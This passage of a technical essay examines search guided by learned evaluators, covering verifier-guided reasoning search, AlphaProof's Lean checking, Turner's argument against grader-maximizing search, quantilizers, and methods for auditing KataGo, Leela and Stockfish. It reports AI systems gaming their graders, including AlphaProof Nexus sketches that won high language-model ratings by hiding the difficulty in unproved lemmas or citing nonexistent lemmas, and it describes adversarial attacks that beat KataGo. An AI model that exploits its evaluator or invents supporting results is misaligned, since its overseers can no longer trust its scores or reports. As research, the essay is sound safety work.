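The best evidence on the other side comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their generators were small *reasoning models*, trained to write long chains of thought before answering, that DeepSeek had distilled from its large model R1. They trained a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions and used it in a beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens, with a weighted vote at the end. The table gives mean accuracy on four high-school competitions:

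| Generator | Answers' worth of sampling | Majority vote | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Majority voting doesn't use a verifier, so the gain over it combines the effects of the verifier and the search. With the smallest generator, using the same verifier only to weight the votes gave 43.2 percent, so the verifier accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points and the search for the other 2.5. With two older process reward models in place of the new verifier, search beat weighted voting by only 0.4 points, which is well within the noise.

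Long blocks may partly explain the success. A 16,000-token solution is checked only about four times, whereas a search over single steps might check it dozens of times, so the same error rates per check produce fewer errors per solution.

Search's advantage nearly disappeared with the largest generator. On one competition, AIME 2025, search scored 59.6 percent and plain voting scored 67.0, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The verifier's training data may explain this. Generators of several sizes wrote the beginnings of the solutions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model always wrote the endings. The verifier therefore learned to predict whether the smallest model would succeed from a given point, and the 14-billion-parameter model may succeed from points where the smallest one fails. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

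Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found gains for several kinds of tree search. On GSM8K with LLaMA-3-8B, best-of-n reached 81.9 percent, while Monte Carlo tree search reached 83.8 percent but generated 13 times as many tokens. They then repaired both the search and the evaluator in a best-first system. They changed the search to merge partial answers with the same meaning but different wording, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". They also trained the verifier, which acts as the evaluator, to give steadier scores and averaged several copies of it.

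| Best-first search on GSM8K | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Merging duplicates | 83.6% | 880 |
| Steadier scores | 84.7% | 2,250 |
| Both | 85.2% | 870 |

Repairing the evaluator improved accuracy more than repairing the search did, but the search repair saved more computation. With both repairs, tree search beat best-of-n by 3.3 points while generating almost the same number of tokens. However, only tree search used the steadier verifier, which might have improved best-of-n too. The token counts also exclude the computation needed to run several verifiers. Wei and colleagues recommend separately reporting the computation used by the generator, the verifier and any final check, which would make such comparisons easier to judge.

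### Separating the final pick from the search

Newer work gives a clearer view of the last stage. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, ran beam search with two verifiers and two ways of picking the final answer. One verifier estimates whether each step is correct, and the other predicts whether the whole solution will end up right. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The figures are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic:

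| Verifier guiding the beam | Pick the highest score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| Predicted outcome | 58.7% | 60.7% |

In the top left cell, search scored below the 47.9 percent that a single sample reached without search. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the finished answers raised the search score by 11 points without changing the search itself. So in many of these failures, the beam already held the right answer but the system picked another one.

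Replacing the verifier helped even more, by 12.7 points. An example from Fadeeva and colleagues suggests why. A step that restates the problem or lists its constraints is correct, so the first verifier scores it highly, but it brings the solution no closer. As with the empty translations, the network may have learned its training target well, and the mistake was to judge how promising a step was by whether it was correct.

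The verifier was trained on problems from MATH. On that dataset, step-by-step beam search scored 77.4 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for a single sample. On science questions, beam search scored only 44.8 percent, below the single sample's 56.0. Larger budgets made beam search worse on the science questions and on olympiad problems but not on MATH.

Fadeeva and colleagues propose a less strict search. It draws a next step from the generator and accepts it with a probability that depends on both verifiers' scores. If it accepts none of five candidates, it uses one of them anyway. The final answer is decided by a vote among five solutions produced this way. This method reached 63.1 percent, compared with 59.4 for weighted voting among 25 independent answers, while generating about the same amount of text. Beam search with both verifiers and a vote reached 60.8, so the less strict selection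 accounts for 2.3 of the 3.7 points gained.

### Repairing the search around a faulty verifier

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) splits the chance of failure in each round into the same two parts as Yu and colleagues. The first is the chance that the generator produces no viable candidate, which is (1 − p)^N if each of N candidates is viable with probability p. With p = 0.1, this is 18.5 percent for 16 candidates and 0.1 percent for 64. The second is the chance that a bad candidate outscores all the viable ones. A search that keeps one candidate has to avoid both failures in every round, so small risks accumulate over a long solution.

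They argue that a wider search also gives bad candidates more chances to receive an inflated score, but it gives viable candidates more chances too. Suppose one candidate in ten is viable, and viable candidates score one standard deviation higher on average, with the independent normal errors that Joo and Klabjan assume. A viable candidate then gets the top score 34 percent of the time with 10 candidates and 53 percent with 100. Under these assumptions, selection improves as the search widens, but Yu and colleagues found that it stalled or got worse. The errors of real verifiers must therefore differ from the assumed ones, probably because similar candidates share the same error or because a few scores are far too high.

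Joo and Klabjan's remedy does account for shared errors. It keeps the verifier's scores but chooses a set of partial answers that score well and differ from one another, so that the same scoring error is less likely to affect the whole beam. On 500 MATH problems with 64 candidates, Phi-3.5-mini solved 66.4 percent with ordinary beam search, 65.8 percent with best-of-n and 70.2 percent with their method. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 76.6, 76.8 and 78.8 percent, in the same order.

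Here a change to the search reduced the damage from the verifier's errors without making the verifier any more accurate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reaches a related theoretical result, showing that a sampling method that can undo earlier steps limits how far a verifier's errors grow.

Sometimes the search causes the failures. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search fell on GSM8K and on Game24, a number puzzle, once the search budget grew past a moderate size. Changing the rule for choosing which steps to explore, while keeping the same model and training, made accuracy rise with the budget again.

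### How far results from small models carry over

Parameter count is a poor guide to how strong these generators are. The Mistral 7B generator that Wang, Song and colleagues used solved 30.2 percent of 500 MATH problems with its most likely answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a later and much smaller model, solves 70.6 percent with a single sample. Overrated partial answers were still a problem with the stronger generator, which is some evidence that the problem isn't just a weakness of early models.

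All these generators are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. On problems of the same difficulty, a frontier generator would leave fewer cases in which every sample is wrong, so a larger share of the remaining failures would come from selection and the final pick, unless the verifier improved as well. Yu and colleagues did not vary the verifier's size or the amount of its training data, and they say that more of either might reduce the failures.

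Strong reasoning models also do some of the search themselves. They try an approach, correct mistakes and start again within a single answer, so a step that looks bad may be corrected later. A verifier that scores steps separately could reject a solution that would have succeeded. This could explain the small gain with the 14-billion-parameter generator, but so could the mismatch in the verifier's training.

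The share of failures attributed to each stage and the 90 percent threshold depend on the generator, verifier and sampling budget, so an engineer would have to measure them again for a new system. But with models of any size, a search that can't return to a rejected path needs a verifier with a lower error rate the more checks it makes.

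## Writing specifications for the search and the evaluator

Teams that build large programs usually write a specification of what each part must do, so that different people can build and test the parts separately. If every part meets its specification and the specifications fit together, the whole program works. Engineers can write useful specifications for a search procedure and for a learned evaluator, but it is hard to make the two specifications fit together.

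### What each specification can say

A search specification can state which actions the search may consider, how large its budget is, and how close the chosen option's score must be to the best score. An exact search returns an option with the best score. Other searches may be guaranteed to return one that scores within ε of the best, or may have no such guarantee.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, is a real example. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a tree search much like AlphaZero's. At each new position, a network proposes six possible next steps of the proof. The search asks for six more only if

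n ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

where n is the number of batches it has already drawn at that position and N is the number of visits. A position therefore needs about 2,150 visits before it gets a second batch and about 6,800 before it gets a third. In training, Hubert and colleagues started each problem with a budget of 250 visits and raised it by 17 percent for each recent failure, up to 16,000. At 250 visits, the search never gets past the first six proposals anywhere in the tree.

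These rules fix the budget exactly, but they leave the choice of actions to the network. They don't guarantee anything about the best score, because a proof can continue in infinitely many ways and the search considers only those the network proposes. A specification can also forbid an action outright, as the hard-coded passing rule did in Go.

For the evaluator, the obvious specification is a level of accuracy on a test set. To see why this is too weak, let a be the amount by which the evaluator overrates the chosen option, and b the amount by which it underrates the best one. Then:

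1. V(chosen) = S(chosen) − a, by the definition of a.
2. S(chosen) ≥ S(best) − ε, because the search meets its specification.
3. S(best) = V(best) − b, by the definition of b.

Putting these together gives

V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ a + b + ε

So only two of the evaluator's errors affect this bound, and the average error over a test set is a poor guide to either. The chosen option has one of the highest scores among the options examined, and high-scoring options are more likely to be overrated. The chosen option also changes when the search changes. An evaluator specification therefore has to state which search it is for, including the budget, and it no longer applies once that search changes. The value networks of MR.Q and MuZero both worked well enough until researchers added a search or replaced the existing one.

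### A small system that meets both specifications and fails

Suppose a warehouse cart chooses a route with four turns and has ten options at each turn, which makes 10,000 routes. A network scores each route from 0 to 100 for speed and safety. The team writes two specifications:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Search | Consider only routes on the site map; score at most 10,000 routes per decision; return a route within 1 point of the best score |
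| Evaluator | Rank at least 99 percent of randomly chosen pairs of routes correctly |

Ten of the routes cut through a loading bay where a truck will hit the cart. Their true value is 0, but the network scores them 99. The other 9,990 routes have true values spread evenly from 0 to 90, and the network scores them all exactly. Only about 0.2 percent of pairs include a loading-bay route, so the evaluator passes easily. The search also passes, because it scores all 10,000 routes and returns one with the highest score, which sends the cart into the loading bay every time.

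An earlier version of the search scored only 50 random routes. It violated the specification, but it encountered a loading-bay route in only about 5 percent of decisions, and its choices had an average true value of 84. The improved search lowered that average to 0 with the same network.

A better evaluator specification would cover the routes that the search returns: "With this search and this budget, the score exceeds the true value by at most 5 points in 99 percent of decisions." Testing this takes one drive per decision instead of 10,000. If the best route's score is also never more than 5 points below its true value, the loss in those decisions is at most 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points. But the team can't check the best route's score without knowing which route is best.

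Even these stricter specifications compare the chosen route only with other routes on the map. If a faster aisle opened last month and nobody added it to the map, the search and the evaluator can both meet their specifications while the cart keeps taking a slower route.

### An evaluator that guides and a judge that decides

In the warehouse, the same network's scores guide the search and decide which route the cart takes. In AlphaProof, a learned evaluator guides the search, but Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks the result.

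In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement in code, and so is its proof. Users normally build a proof from *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean's *kernel*, the part of the program that everything else relies on, then checks the finished proof against the statement. AlphaProof uses Lean as follows:

1. A network with three billion parameters reads what remains to be proved. It proposes six tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. This estimate is the evaluator's score.
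2. Lean runs the tactics. The search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same position.
3. The search chooses where to continue by a rule like KataGo's, favoring positions that seem close to a finished proof. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the proof needs all of them, so the search favors the part that looks hardest.
4. When the search has a complete proof, the standard Lean program checks the whole file again.

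The last step also confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that makes it accept an unfinished proof, and AlphaProof's search uses a similar one so that it can work on one goal at a time. The axiom check would expose any placeholder left in the final proof.

If the evaluator scores a dead end as nearly finished, the search wastes visits there. If it scores the right path as hopeless, the search may run out of budget before finding a proof. Neither mistake can get a false proof accepted, so overestimation by selection only wastes time. Raising the budget from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips increased the share of solved problems from 33.2 to 43.7 percent on a set of 258 past olympiad problems. By contrast, when a reward model made the final choice in best-of-n sampling, a larger search could bring accuracy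 close to zero.

An exact judge also makes a very unreliable generator useful. Some problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad required an answer as well as a proof, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model write 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99 percent of the wrong candidates for one problem, 98 percent for another and 7 percent for a third. It then proved the right answer for all three.

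### When the search exploits its guide

AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, has a weaker guide for its search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote *sketches*, Lean proofs that still contain placeholders. Other language models compared the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search returned most often to the highest-rated ones. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

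Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the system failed to solve. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem. Instructions not to do this didn't prevent it. Others relied on nonexistent lemmas that the model described as known results. These sketches got high ratings without getting closer to a proof, which is the same failure as an overrated route through the loading bay. Here it wasted only computing time, because Lean doesn't accept a proof with unproved steps.

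A specification should therefore state the cost of a guide, which Tsoukalas and colleagues measured. A simple agent without ratings or shared sketches also solved all nine problems. The full system cost between a fifth and a half as much on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on the others. The comparison is biased toward the full system because it includes only problems that system had solved.

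Exact judging also takes little time. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proof-search service that spends 86 percent of its running time generating text and 9 percent on Lean's checks. Using an openly available language model and no special training, the service proved 670 of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition and 850 of 866 statements about program correctness.

### Proving the wrong statement

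Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Hubert and colleagues found such statements in a widely used benchmark and corrected them before testing AlphaProof.

They report that automatically translating problems into Lean is still error-prone. Their translator got 60 percent of 50 olympiad problems right, with 81 percent in algebra and 33 percent in combinatorics. The errors did little harm in training, because the system could still practice on mistranslated problems. For the 2024 olympiad, human experts wrote the Lean statements, and one combinatorics problem took them more than a day.

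*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 wrong statements. Some errors came from the translation into Lean, and others from the original text, which may leave out an obvious condition or contain a mistake. In two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, the word "density" was ambiguous because it has several definitions. The system first proved them under one definition, then proved the intended versions after people clarified the wording.

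Searching through many problems makes this risk worse, for the same reason that the highest of many scores is usually too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems are misstated, half of those are easy to prove by accident, and the system can solve 2 percent of the correctly stated ones. It will then produce 25 proofs of misstated problems and 19 real solutions. These numbers are invented, but *Formal Conjectures* reports the same pattern: inspecting the proofs and disproofs that automatic provers find mainly reveals misstated problems.

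They use this as a test, and also prove simple facts about each new definition to see whether it behaves as expected. Such facts and tests make up more than a third of the collection. Another safeguard is to write the statement before anyone has a proof. A recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, passed Lean's check against a statement already in the collection.

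Asking the AI to review its own statements is a weaker safeguard. *AI4SLT* (2026), which translates part of statistical learning theory into Lean, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the model. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested ever larger rewrites of the proof, until a person found counterexamples. Repeated failure to prove a statement is at least a sign that it is false, but there is no such sign when a statement is true and easier to prove than intended.

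### Turner's argument against searching for the highest grade

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have an exact judge. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that without one, searching over all plans for the one that a grader rates highest is a bad design from the start. Turner's example is an AI that should make diamonds:

1. A grader looks at a plan and predicts how many diamonds it will produce.
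2. The AI searches all possible plans for the one with the highest grade.
3. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so they include some that the grader overrates enormously. If the grader is a simulated person, a plan might contain an argument that confuses this person into giving a huge number.
4. If even one such plan scores above the best honest plan, the search returns it.

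The designer would have to build a grader that is right about every plan, including the most misleading ones, and Turner doubts that anyone can. Making the search stronger only makes it better at finding the grader's mistakes. Turner compares this with a child who wants only to do what his mother would rate as working hard. As the child gets cleverer, he looks for ways to impress her without working, which a child who cares about the work itself has no reason to do.

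The argument doesn't apply to every search or every evaluator. Turner exempts an agent that grades a few plans and picks the best, because it isn't trying to find the highest grade that any plan could get. Turner also exempts a grader that approves only a few plans written down in advance. The argument doesn't apply to Lean either, because Lean is reliable on every input, so a search over all possible proofs would find no grading mistakes.

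The closest measured case is exact search in machine translation, which found the highest-scoring of all possible translations. The result was often an empty translation, even though nobody had designed it to fool the model.

### Three replies

KataGo's evaluator is a large network that its developers updated, but new attacks kept beating the retrained versions. This weakens the reply that the objection applies only to simple graders that never change, and not to a grader that weighs thousands of considerations, has a sense of what looks suspicious, and learns from its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, points out that Go should have been a favorable case, because the whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent.

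The Go results don't settle the matter, because the attackers were separate programs that trained for a long time to beat KataGo. An agent's own search usually has far fewer chances to find its grader's errors. The FAR.AI essay rates the incentive to exploit a learned helper as high when a system is trained to score well on a reward model, and low when it is trained to imitate examples. These ratings are the group's judgement, but they are a reasonable guide to where Turner's argument is strongest. In the robot experiments, which did involve an agent's own search, a more pessimistic grader repaired much of the damage, even though it was still imperfect.

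Another reply is that a wider search also finds more good plans, which may outweigh the bad ones. This was true of Leela Chess Zero in four-piece endgames, but false in translation and for the reward model choosing among 512 answers. One likely reason is that looking further ahead in a chess endgame brings the search closer to checkmate, where the rules decide the outcome. Adding candidates to best-of-n brings in no such outside evidence, because the same reward model judges them all. Turner's all-plans search is the extreme case of adding candidates this way, so the reply is weakest for the kind of search the argument is about.

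One reply is that a capable agent could reason about its grader's flaws. It could predict the results of choosing plans by exhaustive search, not just the results of carrying out a particular plan. It would conclude that exhaustive search tends to return a plan that scores well because of those flaws, and use another method. Turner largely agrees, but only for an agent that cares about diamonds. An agent that cares only about the grade has no reason to avoid such a plan.

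No experiment covered here has tested an agent that reasons in this way. The closest cases are corrections that people designed: stopping best-of-n at a tuned number of answers, penalizing unfamiliar answers, or having Stockfish adjust its scores after comparing them with deeper searches. All helped to some degree, and all needed information besides the evaluator's score. An agent can reason about a flaw in its evaluator only if it has some evidence of the flaw from another source. KataGo had no such evidence when it scored its doomed rings as safe.

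### Quantilizers

If the grader can't be perfect, a designer can limit how strongly the search optimizes its score. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in 2015, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted *base distribution* of actions, such as those human drivers usually take. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

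This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the evaluator. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So for any kind of cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

Take the warehouse again, and let the base distribution choose all 10,000 routes equally often. The loading bay then comes up once in 1,000 trips. Because the network gives those ten routes its highest scores, they are always in the top fraction, which is the worst case for the quantilizer:

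| Fraction kept | Routes kept | Chance of the loading bay | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 45.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 80.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

Keeping 10 percent of the routes gives most of the benefit of searching and raises the risk tenfold, the most the bound allows. If driving through the loading bay once costs $100,000, the expected cost per trip rises from $100 to $1,000, and the team can decide whether the better routes are worth the extra $900.

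Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Its density, n·u^(n−1), never exceeds n, so the expected loss is at most n times that of a single answer. The bound is useful only if bad answers are rare. If a generator gets most questions wrong, the bound on its error rate at n = 512 is far above 100%.

A quantilizer relies on the base distribution being safe on average and on good actions being common enough to appear in its top fraction. A theorem prover that needs a one-in-a-million proof would get little from a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. With q at 10 percent and ten steps, the probability of a disastrous sequence could rise by a factor of 10^10. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over those plans. Turner objects that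 nobody has said where such a distribution would come from or how to choose q. A year of drivers' records might be enough for the warehouse, but it is much less clear what could be used for a task that no person has done.

### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a use for a separable search in 2022. The proposal, "retarget the search", applies to networks that have learned to search internally. A system that pursues many different subgoals would benefit from one general search process that accepts a goal as input. If researchers could find that process inside the network, along with the network's representation of what people want, they could use that representation as the search's goal, and the system would then search for plans that serve it.

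This assumes that the network contains such a search, that it keeps the goal separate from the rest, and that it has a concept close enough to the intended goal. It also assumes that researchers have the tools to find the search and the concept. In the systems described here, the search is already separate because programmers wrote it, and they can make it use a different evaluator with a small change to the code. This makes these systems a reasonable place to study what retargeting would involve.

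AlphaProof uses the same search and network to try to prove whatever statement the user supplies, or its negation, so its target changes with every problem. But its network learned to guide the search toward many different targets by training on about 80 million statements, and Lean defines each target exactly. KataGo would be harder to retarget because its policy prior learned from searches for winning moves in Go. If a programmer replaced the evaluator with one for another goal, the search would still mostly examine winning moves until someone retrained the prior.

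Turner's argument also applies to a retargeted search. If the new target is a concept the network has learned, the search will look for the plans that best match it, including plans that match only because the concept is slightly wrong. Wentworth's proposal replaces the goal of the search, but whether the result is safe still depends on how accurate the new goal is on the plans the search finds.

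## Auditing the parts and predicting the whole

An audit has to test the evaluator on the options the search finds, because that is where the evaluator's errors affect decisions. The steps below begin with measurement because reading a search tree or a network takes hours of expert time, and the auditor can use the measurements to decide where to look.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
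|---|---|---|
| Fix and record the setup | whether the failure repeats | its cause |
| Score the evaluator on leaves from real searches | how wrong the scores behind the decision were | whether the search skipped something better |
| Test at the deployed budget and above it | whether more search removes the failure, and at what cost | failures nobody has found yet |
| Train an attacker and report its compute | that failures exist, and what finding them costs | what a stronger attacker would find |
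| Read the search tree | what the search considered and how it scored | why a leaf got its score |
| Inspect the network | which inputs and which parts of the network go with the error | often, whether those parts cause it |

### Making the failure repeatable

The record should name the versions of the network and the search code, the search budget, the number of threads, the random seeds and the hardware, because small differences in these can change the results. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues found in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) that Stockfish on a single thread gives exactly the same scores every time. But when they used a slightly different build of the same version to repeat an earlier team's check of a world championship game, they found one inconsistent score instead of four. The next version of Stockfish produced none. With several threads, even repeated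 runs on one machine can differ, because the threads share results and finish in varying order.

It is better to record the budget in visits than in seconds. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes an experiment in which Stockfish had 10 milliseconds per move, first on a shared server and then on a modern laptop that probably searched more positions in that time. The second run also used newly written game code, so either the hardware or the code could have caused a change in the results.

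Some programs have no option to fix the random seed. Leela Chess Zero, for example, has none for the noise it adds at the root of the search tree in training games. An auditor of such a program can repeat the search many times and report how often the failure appears.

### Scoring the leaves behind a decision

Next, the auditor logs every position that the network scored during the failing search and grades a random sample of them with an oracle or a much deeper search. This sample shows the evaluator's usual error in this kind of search. The auditor separately grades the leaves that determined the values of the chosen move and its best rival, because the search tends to select leaves that the network overrated.

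The policy prior needs its own test. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the final policy output of Leela's network ranks a wrong move first, although an earlier layer ranked the right one first. In 97.0 percent of them, the same network's value output scored the position after the right move above the position after the wrong one. In those puzzles the error was in the prior, so retraining the evaluator would have been wasted effort.

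Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data, with a median of 861 visits. The search gave most of its visits to a wrong move in only 49 of the puzzles. In most of those, the value output rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits. The failures that remained with search were therefore mostly evaluator errors.

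### Equivalent positions as a substitute for an oracle

Without an oracle, an auditor can still check whether scores are consistent. *Metamorphic testing* changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, applied this to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They used several relations:

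- Reflecting the board about its central axis should leave the score unchanged.
- Swapping the colors and turning the board around should only reverse who is ahead.
- Replacing a piece with a better one should not lower that side's score.
- Playing the move Stockfish recommends should leave the score about the same.

Stockfish deviated noticeably from every relation. When Martin and colleagues reran the color swap under the same conditions, the two scores differed by more than a tenth of a pawn in 30.9 percent of positions and by more than a whole pawn in 10.5 percent. (A pair also had to exceed a relative limit to count.)

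But the original study searched only ten half-moves deep, and many of its positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues tested 21,000 positions from real games at a depth of 20. Averaged over all tolerances, the reflection test failed in 3.4 percent of them, and it almost never failed by more than 0.3 pawns. Depth alone did not explain the improvement, since deeper search made the color-swap test fail slightly more often on the original positions.

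They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. After they changed the code to list both positions' moves in matching order, the difference between the color-swapped scores vanished in 95.4 percent of the random positions and 64.5 percent of the real ones at depth 10. At depth 20 it vanished in only 10.0 and 4.9 percent, respectively, although about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. They conclude that the inconsistency is a feature of how chess engines search and not a bug. This is convincing at depth 10, but much of the inconsistency at depth 20 remains unexplained.

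Plain alpha-beta would return the same score whatever the order of the moves. The order probably matters here because Stockfish searches moves late in the list less deeply. So the test looks like a check on the evaluator, but it mostly detected effects of the search. To test the evaluator alone, an auditor should compare the static scores of the two positions, without any search.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied similar checks to Leela and to Stockfish, using both Stockfish's neural evaluator and its old hand-written one. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), both engines violated all four checks. These checks also used complete engines, so a violation could come from either the search or the evaluator.

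Passing such a test proves little, because the network can give both positions the same wrong score. If we rotate a Go board with a doomed ring of stones by 180 degrees, KataGo will probably overrate the ring again. Breaking the ring by changing one stone is a more useful metamorphic test, because it tests a specific hypothesis about what misleads the network.

### Testing budgets and attackers

Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete Leela engine on their 8,648 puzzles at six budgets:

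| Nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The score without search is zero by design, because the test set contains only puzzles that the network gets wrong without search. An auditor whose system runs at 800 nodes would report about 190 remaining failures. Testing at larger budgets shows which of these a faster computer would fix. Some would remain, because the engine missed 71 puzzles at every budget. Slightly more than 71 were unsolved at 2,048 nodes, so the engine must have solved a few with less search and then missed them at 2,048.

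These puzzles come from a fixed collection, whereas an attacker looks for new failures. An attacker's result means little unless readers know how much compute it used. Wang and colleagues used 1,154.9 days of processor time on V100s, an older type of AI chip, to retrain their attacker against a KataGo network that had learned to handle the first ring attack. They stopped because of a conference deadline, and the training curve suggested that more compute would have raised the win rate.

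The first attacker's training shows how misleading an early stop can be. After about 270 million training steps, it was mostly building rings and doing very well against victims that did not search, but until nearly 500 million steps it struggled against victims that did. An auditor who stopped the training at 400 million steps would have reported that search protects KataGo from this attack.

### Reading the search tree

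A complete log lists the positions the search examined, the number of visits to each, the score of each leaf and the values backed up from those scores. With this log and the search code, an auditor can recompute the final choice and see whether the right option received no visits, or received some and scored badly. The auditor can't tell from the log why a leaf got its score, because a network with millions of weights computed it.

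Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied whether people can find faults by reading such trees. Their agent played Tug of War, a strategy game they built with the StarCraft II engine. Two players buy buildings that send soldiers along two lanes toward the opponent's bases. Before each 30-second wave, the agent searches two waves ahead. It considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of the opponent's for the first wave, then 5 and 3 for the second, which gives up to 3,000 leaves. A learned ranker picks the actions, a learned model predicts their results and a learned evaluator estimates the chance of winning. Unlike MuZero's, the predicted states are readable, because they list the health of each base and the number of soldiers in each area.

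Five people took part, three developers of the system and two designers of the agent. They worked together for about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. They looked mainly at decisions just before the estimated chance of winning fell suddenly, and at decisions where the estimates varied widely between actions. They found several faults in the learned model:

- It predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow.
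- It predicted enemy soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- It predicted different numbers of soldiers in a lane depending on what the players bought for the other lane.

They also found faults in the evaluator. In one case, it gave the agent a chance of winning after the model had predicted the destruction of the agent's base. Lam and colleagues note that the search code could be partly at fault, since it should have ended the game there. In another case, the evaluator gave two nearly identical states very different forecasts of which enemy base would fall.

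The team then wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for impossible gains in health. In four of the six, the agent had predicted such a gain at the decision just before the losing moment. This is a good use of tree reading, because once a person notices a fault, a computer can check thousands of trees for it. However, the team did not run the script on games the agent won, so we can't tell whether the error contributed to the losses.

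It is also unknown how many faults the five people missed, because nobody had planted known faults or made a complete list to compare with. The faults they describe all break a rule or contradict common sense, and a wrong score for an ordinary-looking state would be much harder to notice. None of their examples is a good action that the ranker left out. The agent can have tens of thousands of possible actions, and the tree shows only 20 of them at the root. The five people had also built the system, so outsiders would probably find fewer faults in the same time.

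A tree that a language model writes out in its reasoning is weaker evidence than a log. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed such trees from models playing four-in-a-row. Removing selected paragraphs of the reasoning showed that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts of the tree, and that the deeper lines had little influence even though the models had written them out.

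### Comparing activations inside KataGo

Finding out why a leaf got its score requires looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, on boards with a complete ring and on copies edited to break the ring.

Layer 26 has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. In two or three of them, the activations differed across the whole board, while the other channels changed much less. The same channels stood out in a handmade position and in one from a real game, and more faintly in one where the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the edit did not affect it. The same channels also differed most between the vulnerable network and a version retrained on rings.

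This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings, but the misjudgement may begin elsewhere. The vulnerable and retrained networks already differed clearly around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether changing the channels would change KataGo's judgement of the ring.

Sandmann and colleagues made a change of this kind in Leela. They suspected that its last layers favor safe moves too strongly, since the right move in most of their puzzles involves a sacrifice. They adjusted the activations after one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had missed. Adjustments in random directions helped far less. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network newly solved 519 and newly failed 129. So the preference for safety causes many of these errors, but it also helps in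 some positions.

### An invented audit record

Suppose a program decides which train enters a single-track line first. It uses Monte Carlo tree search with an exact simulator, and a neural network predicts the total delay. One morning it sends a freight train ahead of an express, and this causes 40 minutes of delay. A dispatcher shows that sending the express first would have caused only 12. A siding was closed that morning, but it was too short for either train to use.

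| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | network 14, search code 3.2, 800 visits, one thread, seed 7; all 20 replays choose the freight train | the failure repeats |
| Leaves | express first: predicted delay 43 minutes, true delay 14; freight first: 38 and 41 | the network badly underrates sending the express first |
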